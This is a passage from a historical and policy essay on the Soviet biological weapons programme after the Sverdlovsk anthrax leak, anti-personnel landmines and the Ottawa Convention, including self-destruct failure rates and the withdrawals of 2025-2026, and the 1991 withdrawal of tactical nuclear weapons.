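Sahl and colleagues later recovered the bacterium's DNA from preserved tissue of two victims and compared it with 193 other anthrax genomes. Its closest relatives were two vaccine strains, but it was consistent with a natural Russian strain, and they found no sign of genetic engineering or drug resistance. Eight years after the Soviet government decided to build its programme around genetic engineering, the weapons plant was evidently still making ordinary anthrax, which was dangerous enough to kill people four kilometres away.

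The city was fortunate that the wind blew the spores away from most of its residents and that anthrax does not pass from person to person. The outbreak therefore ended once the people who had inhaled the spores had died or recovered. The programme had also made weapons from smallpox and plague, either of which could have kept spreading after a leak.

### Why the leak did not end the programme

The Soviet government responded to the Sverdlovsk leak as it had to the plague deaths of 1937. It closed the production plant and moved the work farther away, to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. It kept the weapon and evidently regarded the accident as a problem with the plant's location.

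In the United States, a leak that killed sheep had helped turn senators and newspapers against the chemical and biological programmes. The Soviet leak killed at least 66 people but had no comparable effect. The families did not know what had killed their relatives, and the officials who knew did not have to answer to voters or newspapers. Most of the victims were local residents and factory workers who, like the victims of gas attacks in Iraq and Syria, had no say in the decision to have the weapon.

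The Biological Weapons Convention may even have made the Soviet Union less likely to respond honestly. By 1979, admitting that a weapons plant had leaked would also have meant admitting that the country was violating a treaty it had helped to write. The treaty also gave inspectors no way to find out about such an accident.

### Defectors, inspections and collapse

The programme's decline began when people who worked in it talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American intelligence. Both governments protested to Moscow. Internal papers published in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders rebuffed the protests and debated how to maintain the cover-up. The defection made the secret much harder to keep but did not by itself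 persuade them to stop.

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Yeltsin had been the top Communist Party official in the Sverdlovsk region when the leak happened. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the anthrax outbreak. The head of the committee he had set up to oversee disarmament then publicly doubted that explanation.

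Yeltsin ordered the programme closed, and in September 1992 Russia promised to let American and British experts visit its biological sites. It never gave them access to the military institutes, which the Defence Ministry kept running in secret. The Soviet collapse did more to curtail the programme than this promise did, because it left the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in an independent Kazakhstan and removed the government that had paid for Biopreparat. Even so, Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in Theriot's review for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, concluded that the Russian Defence Ministry had kept some ability to maintain an offensive programme. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

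Exposure put the programme under pressure, and the breakup of the Soviet Union did the lasting damage. Fear of losing control of the weapons played almost no visible part in any of this.

### Russia's compliance today

In its annual arms control report, the U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and has absorbed the Soviet one instead of dismantling it. The report cites costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, north-east of Moscow, which once developed viruses as weapons. It also says that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in the yearly declarations that Convention members exchange, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

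This evidence shows that Russia is hiding something, but most of it would also fit a secret defensive programme. The American government may have better evidence that it has not published, but its record on such charges is mixed. It was right to suspect a leak at Sverdlovsk when Meselson still found the meat story plausible. In the same period it wrongly accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spreading a toxin, and Meselson helped show that the supposed toxin was bee droppings.

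European governments made a narrower charge in February 2026. They reported that someone had used epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, and connected it to the death in prison of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Giordano 2026, *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). The United States considered the finding credible, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants international inspectors to investigate in Russia. Killing a prisoner with a toxin would violate the law, but it would be weak evidence that Russia could wage biological war.

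In June 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry cited newly declassified American documents as proof that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The documents reportedly include a map of laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and other diseases. Public health laboratories study the same diseases, so the map does not prove that there was a weapons programme. The KGB made a very similar claim to Soviet scientists in the 1970s, telling them that the Americans had hidden their weapons work in civilian institutions.

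In October 2026 the American and Russian governments were arguing about the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia. Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The State Department sent Moscow a formal request for information, as Knox reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026). It also warned that Russia's silence was contrary to its international health obligations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Nothing made public so far connects the death to weapons. Plague still occurs naturally in Russia, so laboratories there have a peaceful reason to study it, and workers can catch the diseases they study. But until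 Russia releases the details, foreign governments cannot confirm that the worker was infected during peaceful research.

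## Anti-personnel landmines: the ban, self-destructing mines and the return since 2025

Almost every army once kept anti-personnel landmines. Most governments renounced them in a 1997 treaty, mainly because mines kept maiming civilians after wars ended. Since 2025, five governments close to Russia have left that treaty, and the United States has dropped most of its own limits. Nearly all of this happened in the open, unlike the Soviet germ weapons programme, so the reasons are easier to examine.

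### How a mine escapes control

A soldier who lays a mine does not choose who sets it off. According to *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, pressure-activated mines explode under 5 to 50 kilograms, so a small child can be heavy enough to set one off. Others explode when someone catches a tripwire. A mine that blows off a shepherd's foot has harmed the wrong person while working as designed, unlike an unexploded shell, which is dangerous because it failed.

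Mines also outlast the fighting, and those that armies laid in Libya and Europe during the Second World War were still causing casualties more than fifty years later. The plastic cases that manufacturers adopted in the 1950s and 1960s keep water out and contain so little metal that a detector can easily miss them. In the mid-1990s, a mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to clear. In 1994, United Nations teams removed about 85,000 mines, while armies and guerrillas laid between two and five million.

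Mines would be much less dangerous if armies knew where they were, because engineers could then remove them after the war. Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, a study for Canada's defence department, concluded that mines became a lasting problem because the people who laid them neither cleared them nor kept accurate records. Poor marking also endangered the soldiers of the army that laid them. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery are even harder to record, because a map can show the area where they fell but not each mine's position.

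### What armies gained from mines

The Red Cross study covers 26 conflicts since 1940. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a British brigadier who had worked in combat engineering and then advised the United Nations on clearing mines. He found no war in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome. At best they had marginal tactical value, under conditions that armies seldom met. He also found that armies had rarely used them as the law and their own manuals required. Laying, marking and guarding a minefield properly takes time and money, puts the soldiers who do it at risk, and closes the ground to their own side.

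The Red Cross had called for a ban two years before it published the study, so it had a stake in the answer. The verdict of its military advisers also changed quickly. In January 1994 the national experts at one of its meetings agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. In February 1996 a different group, of serving and retired officers from eight countries, unanimously endorsed Blagden's conclusions. The second group had a historical survey to discuss and spoke in a personal capacity, so its opinion is worth somewhat more. But deciding the outcome of a war is a demanding test that most of an infantry battalion's weapons would fail.

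Roy and Friesen asked whether the Canadian army needed to replace the mines it had just given up. They found that a determined attacker could usually get through a minefield, and that some combination of machine guns, mortars, artillery and tanks was at least as effective. In Korea, mines could not stop massed infantry, though they helped when soldiers combined them with barbed wire and machine guns. In 1991, Iraq's elaborate minefields failed to slow the American-led coalition, partly because the Iraqis did little to defend them.

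Roy and Friesen also found that mines had considerable advantages. They made movement difficult for small units, affected the pace of operations, and were cheap, light and easy to use. Casualty figures do not capture all of their effect, because fear of mines can make a patrol take another path, which helps the defender without hurting anyone.

A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Janes in 2021 made a stronger claim, calling mines a vital tool that the United States could not responsibly give up, particularly against a much larger enemy early in a war. A defender in that position has the least time to bring up substitutes. Both historical studies also predate the war in Ukraine, where Russian minefields, covered by artillery and aircraft, helped to stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023. Anti-tank mines probably accounted for most of that effect, but anti-personnel mines make them harder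 to clear by hand.

### Blowback in Korea and Vietnam

Campaigners for a ban have often claimed that mines caused a third of American casualties in Vietnam, and that many of these casualties involved explosives the enemy had taken from the Americans. Roy and Friesen attribute up to 11% of the Americans killed in action and up to 15% of the wounded to mines and booby traps. By their figures, mines and booby traps caused at most 15% of these casualties overall, less than half the share campaigners claimed.

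The two figures can both be right if the larger one, a third, describes only particular units or periods, since it is too high for the whole war. Most of the mine casualties occurred while troops were clearing roads, so mines could easily have caused a third of the casualties in a unit with that job.

The 11% and 15% figures cover every mine and booby trap, whoever made it, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the US Army's own mines. The Viet Cong lifted and reused American mines, and the army took the problem seriously enough to fit some mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. In Korea, as in the Second World War, the share of losses from all mines and booby traps was below 4%, so the army's own mines can have caused only a small part of its losses there. As at Loos, the weapon hurt enough of its user's own soldiers to be remembered, but far too few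 to affect the result.

### The Gulf War

Some American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War were reluctant to lay mines on ground that their own or allied troops might have to cross, according to *Military Operations* (2002), an audit for the US Congress by the General Accounting Office. American forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the Gulf and used 117,634, or about one in twenty. About 28,000 of the mines used were anti-personnel and the rest were anti-tank, and all were types that were supposed to destroy themselves after a set time.

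Nearly all of them were Gator mines, which aircraft scatter from cluster bombs. Pilots dropped them on an airbase in Kuwait, along the flanks of American units, and around bridges and culverts where Iraq might have been hiding Scud missile launchers. The services could not show that the mines had killed any Iraqi soldiers, destroyed a launcher or changed the path of a unit. GAO did not conclude that the mines were useless. Many records had disappeared, and there is no wreckage to count when an enemy avoids a minefield. Still, the Pentagon had good reason to report a success if it knew of one.

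The reluctant commanders feared that the mines would kill their own troops and get in the way of their advance. A joint postwar report by the services stated that commanders "were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines", and attributed this to poor training as well as to the weapon. The army had restricted practice with its older anti-personnel mines because they were too dangerous, so its soldiers had hardly handled them before the war. One officer told GAO that his unit had suffered ten casualties from a single type of mine while training in Germany in 1990.

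The Americans had brought more than 200,000 of those older mines, which stay active for years, and reported using none, although no treaty banned their use and their orders allowed it. This is some of the best evidence for any of these weapons that poor control deterred the people who had to use them, because the officers were writing for colleagues and not trying to please the public. But the war was unusual, because the coalition was attacking with overwhelming strength over ground it expected to cross within days. An army trying to hold a border against a larger enemy has more need of obstacles and less need to cross the ground it mines.

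Mines caused 81 of the 1,364 American casualties that the services recorded. The services attributed none of the 81 to American mines, although in many cases they could not tell what had exploded. Unexploded American cluster munitions caused another 80 casualties, so officers had good reason to worry about what their own side had left on the ground.

### How many self-destructing mines fail

Self-destructing mines have a timer to address the complaint that mines stay dangerous long after they are laid. The idea is related to the 1907 rule that certain sea mines must become harmless. In 1991 the American timers ran for four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, after which the mine was meant to blow itself up. If the timer failed, the battery would run down within 120 days and the fuse would stop working.

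The Pentagon told GAO that the timer worked 99.99% of the time, so that one mine in 10,000 would fail to destroy itself. Applied to the Gulf War, that gives

117,634 × 0.0001 ≈ 12 duds.

The battery safeguard should have disabled nearly all of the 12 mines. The Pentagon put its reliability at 99.999% or better. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the expected number of live mines after 120 days is 12 × 0.00001, or about 0.0001, and the chance that even one remained live anywhere in Kuwait or Iraq was roughly one in 8,500. Officials quoted in The Washington Times (2020) later gave a higher chance of failure for anti-personnel mines, six in a million that a mine would still be active after its set time. For the roughly 28,000 used in 1991, the expected number still active would be about 0.17.

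Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors, and the company Conventional Munitions Systems cleared one of them. It reported finding 1,977 American mines whose self-destruct timers had failed, more than 160 times the number expected for the whole war. To leave that many at the claimed failure rate, the United States would have had to use nearly 20 million mines, which is more than it owned.

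The Pentagon objected that the company might have misidentified some of what it found, and the objection has some merit. The company counted 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, but the services had recorded firing only 432 of these mines. It also found four anti-personnel duds from Gator bombs for every anti-tank one, although the bombs scattered about three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel mine. Either the anti-personnel mines failed far more often or someone confused the two types.

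Even without the suspect artillery mines, the count is 1,231, about a hundred times the 12 duds expected at the claimed rate. The company had no motive to inflate the count, since Kuwait paid it by the area cleared and not by the item. The Pentagon's manager for mine programmes visited the site and thought the work thorough. According to the US Army's field manual, 2% to 5% of scattered mines could also be expected to fail to self-destruct, which would mean about 2,350 to 5,900 duds from the Gulf War. The company's count fits that range much better than it fits 12.

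The weakest point in the case against the mines is that a dud is not necessarily live. Once its battery dies, it should not explode when someone steps on it. The company's staff treated the duds as dangerous anyway, and some believed they had seen Gator duds explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps from the heat. In a later test of another American system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one of those was a dud that could still explode. At that rate, about 200 of the mines used in the Gulf would have been dangerous, though an estimate based on one mine could be several times too high or too low.

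The Pentagon's figures came from proving grounds, where testers set out nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years and found none live afterwards. That is an impressive record for those conditions, but according to the army's manuals, these mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and vegetation. In Kuwait, blowing sand buried mines that were supposed to lie on the surface.

Even with a 5% failure rate, self-destructing mines are a great improvement on mines with no timer. The same company disposed of about 350,000 landmines in its sector, counting those in abandoned Iraqi stores, and the American self-destructing types made up less than 1% of them. The benefit to civilians is smaller than this suggests, because a farmer cannot tell a dead mine from a live one and has to stay off the field until someone clears it. The Red Cross study expressed doubt that timers would do much to reduce civilian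 casualties, and warned that armies might use far more mines if they could scatter them from a distance.

### The Ottawa Convention

Governments first tried to regulate mines without banning them. In 1996 they amended an existing agreement on conventional weapons to require that anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance destroy themselves, have a back-up in case the timer failed, and be detectable with ordinary equipment. Many defence ministries had resisted anything stricter. The Red Cross complained in its study that each country wanted the rules to fit the mines it already owned.

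Campaigners and a group of sympathetic governments then negotiated a treaty outside that forum. More than 120 countries signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in 1999. Its members may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. They must destroy their stocks, clear their mined land and help the injured. The treaty makes no exception for self-destructing mines. It does not cover anti-tank mines or charges that a soldier fires on command.

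Pressure from charities, newspapers and parliaments grew between the failed attempt at a ban in 1996 and the signing in Ottawa, while the mines themselves changed little. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 for similar reasons, when a weapon that soldiers valued only moderately became an embarrassment to the government. With mines, however, the embarrassment came from the loss of control itself. Campaigners were angry about the victims of old minefields, who were so numerous because mines stay active long after they are laid.

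By 2025 the treaty had 166 members, and 31 countries had not joined, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). The countries outside it included the United States, Russia, China, Pakistan and both Koreas, so the ban never covered the largest armies or some of the most dangerous borders.

### Why Korea kept the United States out

President Bill Clinton was an early supporter of a ban, but he would not give up mines in South Korea. Seoul is close to the border, and North Korea has a very large army on the other side. American planners wanted mines to slow an invasion while reinforcements arrived. In 1996 Clinton restricted the older mines to Korea, and in 1998 he ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives so that it could stop using all anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003.

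American policy then changed with almost every president. Clinton set a goal of joining the treaty in 2006, which George W. Bush abandoned in 2004 and Barack Obama revived without a date (Just Security). Obama allowed anti-personnel mines only in Korea. In 2020 Donald Trump's administration permitted self-destructing mines anywhere (*Trump Administration Authorizes U.S. Military Use of Nonpersistent Landmines*). Joe Biden restored the Korea-only policy in June 2022 (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*). The White House said the "unique circumstances" of the peninsula and the commitment to defend South Korea ruled out a change there (Straight Arrow News, *White House announces US military land mine ban with Korea exception*).

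American use of anti-personnel mines varied much less than American policy on them. Between 1991 and 2024 the United States used them once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Presidents who disagreed about the treaty fought similar wars, against enemies who could not overrun an American army. Forgoing mines put them at little military disadvantage, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint came from principle.

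In late 2024 Biden made the first large exception to his administration's landmine policy by agreeing to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* criticises the decision as a violation of that policy. Biden agreed because Ukraine was losing ground to a larger army, the situation defenders of mines had always had in mind, and not because his general view of the weapon had improved.

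### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the five governments submitted formal notices between 27 June and 20 August, and that each withdrawal could take effect six months later. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of December. Finland and Poland followed early in 2026, with the last withdrawal taking effect on 20 February.

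All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. They now thought they were more likely to need mines. Russia had never joined the treaty and was laying mines in Ukraine on a huge scale, so its neighbours in the treaty were giving up a weapon that their most likely enemy would use. The five countries had learned nothing new about how mines behave, and none argued that mines had become easier to control. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

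Every member that has left the ban is near a threatening neighbour. Nearness to Russia does not fully explain the departures, though, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. The ban has held best among governments that did not expect to fight a large army on their own soil, and many of them lost little by giving up mines.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 its government announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. At their annual meeting in December, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either and that Ukraine remains bound. The rule against leaving in wartime was meant to hold governments to the treaty when they would most want to break it. In practice it has given nervous governments a reason to leave while they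 are still at peace, and it has not stopped Ukraine from using mines.

The other members expressed regret at the five departures. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this response was too weak. Lebanon has since joined the treaty, which now has 162 members.

### Who is being hurt

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports the figure from the campaigners' annual survey, along with an estimate that 84% of the victims were civilians. Half were children. The total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG.

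The withdrawals did not cause this increase, since the first took effect only in the last days of the year. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines in a civil war, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, over 50% more than the year before, because people returning home after the fall of Assad encountered mines and other explosives left from the war.

The Red Cross study estimated that mines claimed about 2,000 victims a month in the mid-1990s, or 24,000 a year. The modern figure counts only recorded cases and misses some, so the true fall is smaller than the difference between the two figures. Even so, far fewer people are probably stepping on mines than before the treaty. Besides Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar, the survey found new use by the governments of North Korea and Iran. Of those five, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Armed groups in a dozen other countries also used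 mines, and such groups cannot join the treaty.

### The American memo of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, cancelled the Biden policy and ordered a new one. He argued in a memo (Department of War, 2025) that mines protect a defending force's flanks, steer attackers to where American weapons can hit them, and reduce the number of soldiers needed. He wanted the new policy to have no geographic limits, let regional commanders decide when to use mines, and end the destruction of working mines.

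Hegseth gave his officials 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend that policy. A month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what American policy was, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published any result of the review since. The memo came with interim rules that apply until Hegseth signs a replacement, so they are presumably still in force.

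Under the interim rules, American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up mechanism that disables them. Commanders may approve their use only in a major war or other exceptional circumstances. The United States still promises not to use persistent mines anywhere, including Korea. These rules are very close to the 2020 policy.

Once engineers had produced a mine with a timer, the United States gave up mines without one and kept the new type. It was probably worried about persistence, or at least persistence was the only complaint it was willing to address. Members of the Ottawa Convention refused to make an exception for mines with timers. Some doubted that the timers worked, and the Kuwaiti duds support that doubt. Even if the timer works, it can take up to 30 days to run out, and until then the mine will explode under anyone who steps on it.

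American mines were apparently back in use within a month of the review's deadline. In March 2026, four munitions experts identified Gator anti-tank mines in photographs from a residential area outside Shiraz, in southern Iran. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the United States was the only party to the war known to have them, and this would be its first use of such mines in more than two decades. *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, points out that the Ottawa Convention does not ban anti-tank mines, and that a self-destructing mine can endanger villagers when it goes off hours or days later.

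The photographs do not show whether anti-personnel mines fell with the anti-tank mines. In 1991, each Gator bomb the US Air Force dropped held 72 anti-tank mines and 22 anti-personnel mines. If the bombs dropped near Shiraz carried the same load, anti-personnel mines would have fallen there too. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth about this and about reports of civilian deaths.

Hegseth's rules also encourage the services to buy systems that soldiers can switch on from a distance when an attack seems likely and switch off when the danger passes. If the switch works, a commander could reopen the ground to his own troops, as American officers wanted to in 1991. But he may still not know who is about to set the system off while it is on.

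## The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

Unlike a landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, a nuclear warhead does nothing until someone arms it, so its owner has to worry about who might do so. In the autumn of 1991 the United States decided to scrap thousands of its own battlefield nuclear weapons, largely because it feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of similar ones.

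### Why the warheads were hard to guard

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, unlike strategic ones, which long-range missiles and bombers carry to the enemy's homeland. By 1991 the Soviet tactical arsenal included artillery shells, short-range missile warheads, bombs, torpedoes, depth charges and land mines, some small enough for one person to carry.

The armed forces had to keep these weapons close to the troops who might use them. Most of the guns, aircraft and ships could use either ordinary or nuclear ammunition, and the Soviet army alone had some 9,000 nuclear-capable guns and mortars in active units. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimates that the warheads were at 146 sites, of which 118 served particular combat units and 28 were larger depots. About 60 of the sites were outside Russia, mostly in Ukraine and Belarus,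 which would soon become independent.

The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had between 7,500 and 15,000 tactical warheads, and later estimates run as high as 22,000. With that much uncertainty, foreign governments could not have noticed a few missing shells and would have had to trust Moscow's own records.

Strategic warheads were easier to protect than tactical ones because elite forces held them at fewer places and most were thought to have technical locks. *With all the Turmoil in the Soviet Union, are Moscow's Nukes Safe?*, a short paper from AUSA, the US Army's professional association, warned in about 1990 that many tactical weapons might lack comparable locks. The warning was hedged and relied on unnamed experts, but it shows that the worry existed before the crisis of 1991.

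### From the coup to the announcements

On 19 August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, the day before eight republics were due to sign a treaty turning the Soviet Union into a looser confederation. The coup collapsed within three days. While it lasted, the American government did not know whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the General Staff controlled the nuclear arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011).

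According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, American intelligence also noticed unspecified "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup. Those forces operated strategic missiles, so the most specific warning sign during the coup did not involve tactical weapons. But it made Washington think about what would happen to every kind of Soviet warhead if the central government disappeared.

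President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for new disarmament proposals, and a small group put them together in about three weeks, keeping the State Department out until the last moment. On the morning of 27 September, Bush spoke to Gorbachev by telephone for 28 minutes. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) records that Gorbachev had already received a letter outlining the plan and discussed it with his defence and foreign ministries. That evening Bush announced the measures on television, said the United States would carry them out whatever Moscow did, and invited Gorbachev to do the same.

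An American delegation flew to Moscow on 5 October to argue for a positive reply. Soon after it landed, the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would make that evening. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, a history that draws on interviews with participants, Koch (2018) judges that the reply was faster and broader than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

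The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December. On 29 January 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin repeated Gorbachev's promises and gave fractions for the categories Gorbachev had left vague. The three presidents' statements are known together as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. They also covered some strategic weapons. Bush took his bombers and 450 missiles off alert, and Gorbachev did the same with 503 missiles.

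### What each side gave up

| Type of weapon | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines | Brought about 1,700 shells and missile warheads back from Europe and destroyed them, along with 400 already at home | Promised to destroy all of them, between 4,000 and 9,000 by the CIA's estimate |
| Naval weapons | Took all of them off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroyed about half and stored the rest | Promised to take them off ships, submarines and land-based naval aircraft (1,300 to 2,800 by the same estimate) and destroy a third |
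| Air-defence warheads | No new commitment | Promised to store all of them and destroy half |
| Bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft | Cut bombs in Europe from about 1,400 to 700, according to press reports | Promised to destroy half |

The American column lists what the government did, but the Russian column is mostly promises, because Russia published much less about what it had destroyed. Even the American figures are not always consistent. Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton whom Corin cites, found that the United States was supposed to have 850 warheads for its Lance missile but had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

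Handler estimated that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 warheads in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, a cut of 77%. He put the Soviet arsenal at between 15,000 and 21,700 warheads in 1991 and the Russian one at 3,590 in 2001, a cut of between 76% and 83%. Some of these cuts would have happened even without the initiatives, but no treaty has produced nuclear cuts as deep.

### How real the danger was

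The strongest evidence that officials feared a loss of control over Soviet warheads is in papers they wrote for each other. A month after Bush's speech, White House staff circulated the National Security Council's *Tactical Systems Paper* (1991), an early draft that called for protecting Soviet weapons against "breakaway republics, breakaway units, terrorists or profiteers". It proposed moving the warheads away from combat units and removing their fuses, so that anyone who captured a depot would not have a usable bomb. It also called for an inventory, with a tag on each weapon.

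Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a coalition of opposition groups with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize Soviet warheads in the early 1990s. If true, this is the best evidence that the danger was more than theoretical. But Sokov and Potter give no exact date and do not describe how close the attackers came, and Corin's review of the same events does not mention the attempt. It is safer to treat the account as a serious report than as an established fact.

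The Soviet military was also worried, and acted first. By early 1991 it had moved tactical warheads out of most of the republics that had no strategic weapons, though Sokov and Potter say the process was still incomplete when Bush spoke. Corin therefore considers many of the fears after the coup exaggerated. That is probably right about the Caucasus, where the unrest was worst, but less convincing about Ukraine, which still had many warheads and a government moving towards independence.

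No government has confirmed the loss of a Soviet warhead. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, who had briefly headed Yeltsin's Security Council, claimed that Russia could not account for many of its portable nuclear charges. Moscow denied it, and none has turned up. The fear may still have been reasonable, because the warheads might have been less secure if the army had left them where they were.

### Giving up weapons to secure someone else's

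A government that fears theft can usually secure its weapons without destroying them, by hiring guards, fitting locks or moving the weapons. The Soviet army had already begun moving its tactical nuclear weapons. Gorbachev went further and promised to destroy most of them, partly because of how the other republics felt about Russia.

Ukraine did not want to send its warheads to Russia but had no plant for dismantling them. Koch reasons that the republics would have been reluctant to hand over weapons that would enlarge the Russian arsenal, and more willing if Russia was going to destroy them as part of an exchange with the United States. The CIA made a similar guess at the time. Planning to destroy the warheads made it politically easier to return them to Russia, where one government would guard them.

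Bush's offer made it easier for Gorbachev to promise that. Moscow had kept its large lead in ground-launched nuclear weapons in the hope of trading it for cuts in Western nuclear-armed aircraft. Bush called on Gorbachev to eliminate the Soviet ground-launched weapons but promised to scrap the American ones regardless, so Gorbachev could follow without appearing to give in to an ultimatum. Gorbachev could also show that he still mattered in Washington while he was losing authority at home.

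This bargain was unusual because American custody of American weapons was not in doubt. The White House draft called the control of tactical weapons "exclusively a Soviet problem". Armies had responded to drifting gas by improving their own weapons, but Washington could not put locks or guards on Soviet warheads. It could only give Soviet leaders a reason to handle them differently, and scrapping similar American weapons was the quickest way to do so.

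It is hard to say how much of the Soviet withdrawal Bush's offer caused. The CIA thought nuclear security had become a top priority in Moscow before he spoke, and the army was already moving warheads. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament and arms control expert, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave up would have become obsolete anyway. But that would have taken years, and in late 1991 the Soviet Union had less than three months left. The offer probably did more to speed up the withdrawal, and to get the removed weapons destroyed, than to start it.

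### What else made the weapons expendable

Bush could make the offer because the United States no longer had much use for the weapons. The army had put nuclear shells and Lance missiles in West Germany to stop a Soviet invasion, but the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved and Soviet troops were withdrawing beyond the weapons' range. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had commissioned a study that recommended eliminating nuclear artillery. It found that the shells were expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become so accurate.

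Powell lost that argument at first. The army, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and Cheney's policy staff under Paul Wolfowitz all opposed him. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to get rid of nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. The coup gave the president a reason to overrule the people who had blocked both proposals, though it did not change the merits of either. Public criticism had similarly given Nixon a reason in 1969 to give up germ weapons that his officials already thought nearly worthless.

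Allied governments also wanted fewer of the weapons. Short-range missiles based in West Germany would have exploded mostly in East or West Germany, and Germans had even less reason to accept them after reunification. Bush had cancelled the Lance missile's replacement and new nuclear shells for Europe in 1990, more than a year before the coup. In July 1990, NATO called for removing all nuclear artillery from Europe if the Soviet Union agreed to do the same.

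Opposition was growing in South Korea too, and removing the American warheads gave Seoul a better argument against North Korea's nuclear programme. In December 1991 President Roh Tae-woo announced that there were no nuclear weapons in the country, and the two Koreas agreed to keep the peninsula free of them, though the North later broke the agreement.

The navy had trouble with port visits because it refused to say whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand turned away an American destroyer for this reason in 1985. Taking tactical weapons off surface ships removed most of the difficulty. But the dispute had lasted for years without persuading the navy to remove them, so easier port visits were probably a side benefit of the withdrawal.

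People had also long worried that nobody could control a nuclear war once it began. The United States had planned to use tactical weapons in a limited war, while Soviet planners expected any nuclear use to lead to all-out war. The CIA reported that by 1991 some Soviet theorists doubted the weapons were useful, because they would damage the area around their targets and escalation would be impossible to control. Both dangers had existed since the 1950s, and both armies had accepted them for decades. The theorists' doubts carried more weight once accurate conventional weapons seemed able to do the same job with less risk.

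Both countries also kept thousands of strategic warheads. START, a treaty they had signed that July, still allowed each side to deploy 6,000. These warheads could replace tactical weapons as a deterrent, but they were poorly suited to stopping a tank column, for which both countries now relied mostly on conventional weapons.

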